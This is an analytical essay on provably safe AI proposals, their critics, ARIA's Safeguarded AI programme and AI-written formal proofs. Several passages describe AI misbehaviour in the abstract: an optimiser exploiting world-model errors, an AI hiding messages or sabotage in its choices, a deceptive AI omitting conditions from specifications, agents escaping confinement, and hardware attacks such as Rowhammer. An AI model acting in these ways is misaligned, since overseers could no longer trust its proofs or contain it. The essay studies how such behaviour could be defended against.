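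The weakness is in choosing the maximum pedestrian speed. Someone who runs at 4 metres per second covers 8 metres in two seconds, which is over the limit, so the proof does not apply to them. If the model allows for a sprinter at 10 metres per second, the car must keep 20 metres away from everyone and can hardly use a city street. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being vacuous. That criticism seems too harsh for distances and speeds, but more convincing for what readers might do with a chatbot's answer, which has no natural limit.

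Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot as evidence that a model can leave out most of the physics. The robot, which beats most human players, trained in a simulation that imitates the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. But this approximation has no certified error bound, as Ammann acknowledges, so the robot is evidence that a simplified model can be useful, though not yet that it can support a guarantee.

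The position paper gives two more general replies. The first is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps a regulator who wants to challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make them any better. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, so its success wouldn't show that a model can be right about every plan the AI might propose, which a guarantee requires.

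Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. Moving the problem helps if the new problem is easier. The position paper's example is chess, whose rules are simpler than a program that plays it well. Likewise, the load limits of a power line are easier to write down than a good switching schedule, but in human biology, writing down the rules is the hard part.

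### How small errors add up

Dickson wrote that advocates want failure rates of 0%. This describes Tegmark and Omohundro better than it does the position paper or Dalrymple, who concedes in *A list of core AI safety problems* that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence will cause a catastrophe. Dickson also argued against probabilistic bounds, saying that even a bound of 1% on the chance of making a pathogen is of little interest when adversaries are looking for the failures.

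A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple rule for how far an imperfect model weakens a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that is provably safe in the model will then be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of avoiding an accident over a million steps is about 37%, by the same arithmetic as for a million grid plans a year. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.9%. But a controller that issues ten commands a second takes a million steps in 28 hours and about 315 million in a year. Over that year, the guaranteed probability is only about 73%, even if ε is one in a billion. The true probability may be higher in each case, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident.

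The proof cannot supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it, usually from observation. To be 95% confident that ε is below one in a billion, an engineer needs to observe about three billion consecutive steps without an error. At ten steps a second, that takes nine and a half years, or less if many copies run at once. The estimate also assumes that conditions during observation resemble those of later use. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI criticise ordinary testing for relying on the same assumption.

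### When the AI finds the errors

The formula also assumes that the AI's choices are independent of the model's errors. Suppose one plan in a million is safe in the model but unsafe in reality. An AI that picks a plan at random will almost never pick one of these, but an AI that examines a million random plans will probably find at least one. If the model's error also makes that plan score better than any plan that really works, the AI will choose it, even without ill intent. The verifier will approve it too, and correctly, since the plan is safe in the model.

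*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raises this problem for specifications as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is a strong optimiser. The same reasoning applies to the world model.

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro pointed to some five million bridges that people use every day. He proposed translating engineers' design rules into Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, so that anyone could check whether an AI's design obeys them. A critic replied that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro agreed that today's practices probably won't withstand powerful adversaries. He would define a class of adversaries and prove the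 design safe against everything they could do, though the proof would not cover an adversary outside that class. Ammann similarly limits the approach to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles.

Ammann would also reduce the AI's freedom to choose. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can either give that solution or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence. This would stop an AI from hiding messages or sabotage in its choice among valid answers, but the optimisation could still exploit errors in the world model. If the task is to find the cheapest safe schedule, the only correct answer may be one that the model gets wrong.

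### Monitors and backups

Proponents would supplement the world model with a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup system when the two diverge. A 2026 article from the University of York lists the conditions to monitor for vehicles, including visibility, sensor confidence and the state of the road. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, because simply switching the system off may be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car is moving.

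Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller keeps control only while the verifier can show that, over the next two steps or so, the system will remain in states from which a more cautious controller can recover. This design doesn't require predicting the distant future, but it still requires knowing which states are recoverable.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because a guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions is more useful if something checks them. But the check has to detect a false assumption in time to respond. A grid operator may have a backup ready when a line behaves unexpectedly, whereas the first sign that a model of a pathogen was wrong might be an outbreak.

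### Writing down what counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, people must state which outcomes are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification needs a very detailed model of the world. One could forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to determine what a black-box system believes. Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because most kinds of data fit several accounts of what people want, however much data there is.

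Dickson's example is misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete. Young proposes enforcing limits physically instead, whatever state the software is in.

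The proponents' best answer is to specify less. Ammann proposes specifying the conditions a system must avoid, one setting at a time, and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. The position paper adds that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but it is much easier to state that the car must not hit one.

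These restrictions are sensible, but they narrow the promised guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but to the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different advocates.

### Protecting infrastructure instead

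Omohundro narrows the aim differently. When a reader asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. He also rejected the objection that no method can verify every program, arguing that engineers can design the programs they need so that proofs exist. For instance, they can give a search that might run forever a time limit and a fallback.

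A reader who favours proof-carrying code accepted that a proof could cover a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions at once. Harm to other systems is harder to rule out. A program's ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a remote database server, and the proof would have to cover every system the program might ever contact to exclude that. Under Omohundro's plan, the server would need its own proof of security. The plan therefore protects only upgraded infrastructure, and he wants to upgrade all of it. He conceded that an AI hiding outside that infrastructure is a "potentially huge" problem.

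### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson's objection about hardware applies even to the modest version of the DNA proposal. A buyer cannot easily tell whether their synthesiser matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer at all. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a chip attack that shows how hard a flaw can be to detect. The attacker adds a tiny capacitor, and a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a backdoor.

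Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system and reveal later changes, though people must also be able to trust the hardware. A signature identifies who vouched for a chip, but it doesn't reveal a flaw that was already there when they signed. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive and continuous inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro would also protect the manufacturing process, and they list making hardware easy to inspect as an unsolved problem.

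A machine built exactly to its design can still behave in ways that a proof rules out. In a Rowhammer attack, a program rapidly and repeatedly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell. The electrical disturbance alters the protected cell, even though the program never writes to it and a proof based on the circuit diagram would show that the program cannot change it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through their hardware. Omohundro proposes modeling the electrical effect and having AI rewrite programs so that they never produce the pattern of memory changes that causes it. This might prevent Rowhammer attacks, but a new attack could use an effect the model omits.

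Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Rowhammer to argue against requiring proof at all in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that anyone could prove a superintelligence will behave well, even in principle, and they think society should sometimes take justified risks. But they are no less worried than Tegmark and Omohundro. They think building superintelligence with today's knowledge would predictably kill everyone, so their case for stopping doesn't depend on whether such a system could ever be proved safe.

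## What has been delivered: ARIA's programme and AI-written proofs

ARIA started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 to build a working version of what the position paper describes. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a gatekeeper. By May 2026, ARIA had stopped counting on that consensus and had chosen cybersecurity as the programme's first application.

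### How the plan changed

The original plan had three parts. Researchers would design languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates, along with software for working in them. A non-profit organisation would develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would then apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA went ahead with the work on languages, funding 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Seven have closed. ARIA wants the projects to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages.

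The main machine-learning work never began. ARIA paid a handful of teams to develop proposals, due by 1 October 2025, for a single £18 million grant, and then cancelled the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer then suggested stopping the competition immediately.

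Nine teams started the first phase of the applications work in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA later cancelled the second phase, which would have taken the work further into physical systems, but let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became its director.

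### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA gave three reasons, and none of them is a finding that the method failed.

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had beaten his expectations, and that general models would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA's £18 million was meant to buy. This is a reason not to pay for specialised training. Better general models, if anything, help the method, which needs capable AI to find proofs, but they don't show that a complete gatekeeper would work.

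ARIA also came to think that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. Without such agreement, the developers of the most powerful systems might not use gatekeepers, and even a technically perfect one would then do little good.

The third reason concerned access to dangerous AI. ARIA had planned around the possibility that high-risk models would not be openly available, and that people might get their benefits only through a guarded interface. It now considers that hypothesis false. This is also a problem of adoption, because the proof behind a guarded interface could still be valid without stopping anyone from using a similar model that has no guard.

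But by cancelling the second phase, ARIA gave up its best opportunity to find out whether world models can be accurate enough for physical systems, where critics doubt this most.

### Eight projects and a red team

ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and proof, designed for large numbers of AI agents to use. It then committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

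ARIA explained the choice in its call for proposals using the concept of "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending bits through wires. The world model for such an attack has to cover the program, the machine it runs on and the bits an attacker might send, so it is small compared with a model of human biology. The definition excludes phishing, badly configured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

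One example target in the call, a verified control plane for WireGuard, shows what such a guarantee might look like. WireGuard is software for making private connections over the internet, and a control plane decides which devices may connect to which others. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach the resources the owner's policy allows, and that this stays true when the owner revokes a device's access. It would assume that WireGuard's own protocol is secure and that whoever issues the devices' identities does so correctly. An attacker who tricked the issuer could therefore get in even if the proof was correct.

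The projects run in eight-week sprints. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving its key properties. An independent red team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to break it. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and choose their next target. ARIA expects each project to employ two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs.

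ARIA gives three reasons for attacking something that has a proof of security: the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real line of attack, and an assumption about the surrounding system may fail in use. A successful attack can reveal these problems, which a proof checker cannot detect. ARIA planned to start the projects on 1 September 2026, and its account of them so far includes their aims but no red-team results.

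### From 27 person-years to 180 million lines

Older evidence suggests that verified software can withstand attack. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a programme that built formally verified software for vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Expert red teams could not break the software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, few organisations could afford to verify their software. HACMS showed that the method worked when someone funded it, but did not establish whether it could be widely adopted.

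AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In a 2025 talk, Tegmark reported results on what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, in a benchmark of 12,504 specifications across the three languages. Dafny uses an automatic solver for many proof steps, while Lean usually needs more of the argument written out, which probably explains part of the gap. On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

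These figures measure how often AI satisfied a specification that somebody had already written, not whether the specification was right or whether AI could have written it.

By 2026 AI was proving properties of software in everyday use. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters) described how a team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in that language. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. A program that leaves every file unchanged also has this useful property, so the proof doesn't show that the files get smaller or that other software can read them.

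A much larger result followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). CompCert, a verified compiler that predates language models, needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years. Length is a poor measure of achievement because machine-written proofs may be longer than necessary, though people don't have to read them.

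The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that the researchers automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and that Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a failure. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

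The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, so they don't apply to the same library compiled for a different kind of processor. A library that never fails in this sense can still return wrong answers. For zlib, the team also used Claude to prove that the version in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for the format, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

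### Can AI write the specification and the model too?

Dickson anticipated some of this in 2024. The fourth challenge in his essay was that AI would help with proofs, but not with modelling and specification until it was too late. Omohundro was more optimistic and forecast that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026.

Proofs have become easier to produce, as Omohundro forecast. Those about compiled code used to be slow work for a few specialists, but Claude has now produced them for more than a hundred libraries. Dickson had not denied that proofs would get easier, so his challenge depends on the other two tasks.

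The fuzzing result is only weak evidence about specifications. A machine produced the formal statements, but it worked from tests that people had written over many years. The main requirement was also that the program shouldn't fail, which suits almost any program, so nobody had to work out what each library was for.

There is better evidence that AI can write models of software. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to audit the Miden virtual machine, a software-defined computer that lets users prove a computation was done correctly. Over six months, the firm's AI agents built analysis tools and a Lean model of the machine, and the Lean work produced 95 machine-checked proofs covering a large part of Miden's core library. The tools exposed several flaws, including one that would have let an attacker forge signatures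 and steal account holders' money.

This model serves as a world model in which the world is a virtual machine. It is an easy case because the machine's own code fixes its behaviour, and anyone who doubts the model can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Even physical processors are harder to model. ARIA notes that manufacturers typically define a processor's instructions only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and that ambiguities come to light when two implementations disagree.

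Fully automatic verification also raises the question of what the proof establishes. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise one of the company's software kits, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct. In their view, now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, whose business is verification, so they have an interest in expertise staying valuable, but their argument seems right.

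A proof checker will reject an untrustworthy AI's bad proofs, but no such checker exists for specifications. A deceptive AI could deliberately leave a condition out of a specification, and every later proof could still be valid.

Ammann acknowledges this in her revised thesis for ARIA. She writes that as proofs become plentiful, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to audit those. ARIA is therefore funding tools that would show a human reviewer edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann lists how much AI can help the programme as an open question, because the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. ARIA also wants teams to verify proof checkers, because it expects AI to find any mistake in a checker that lets a false proof through.

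### Supply chains and power grids

The evidence for physical systems is much thinner. The most detailed example from Safeguarded AI is SAILS, a pharmaceutical supply chain project led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and looked for where guarded AI would be most useful. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems.

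The interviews suggest that this kind of modelling is slow because much of what a model needs to contain is known by the people who run warehouses and schedule deliveries. An AI can't find it in a circuit diagram or a code repository. ARIA has described the models, but not yet a guarantee that a company relies on. It also hasn't reported a guarantee for a working energy grid, though it named energy networks in its original call for applications and still lists grid balancing among its ambitions.

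Dickson therefore looks wrong about software, where AI has begun to help with models and specifications as well as proofs. He may still be right about the physical world. Two years after his essay, the proposals' supporters have produced little evidence against his view there, although they have also tried less than they intended because ARIA changed its plan.

### What verified software leaves undone

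Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he disputes that building it could replace work on the safety of generally capable AI.

His first reason is that he doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks and someone will have to deal with the risks. Tegmark conjectures instead that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. The results of 2026 don't settle this, because compression libraries and virtual machines were conventional software long before AI began to verify them. Nobody has yet extracted a verified program that can hold a conversation as well as a language model.

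Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that AI would not stay confined to being a tool. Once a capable tool is available, he argues, somebody will ask it for the best action, written as commands for a robot. Repeating that request in what he calls a "trivial for-loop" turns the tool into an agent.

Verified software could still limit what such an agent can do, which is presumably why ARIA's targets include containing AI agents. A proof might show that an agent cannot open a file or reach a network address outside its permissions. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and if it is allowed to send emails, it can send a harmful one without exceeding those permissions.
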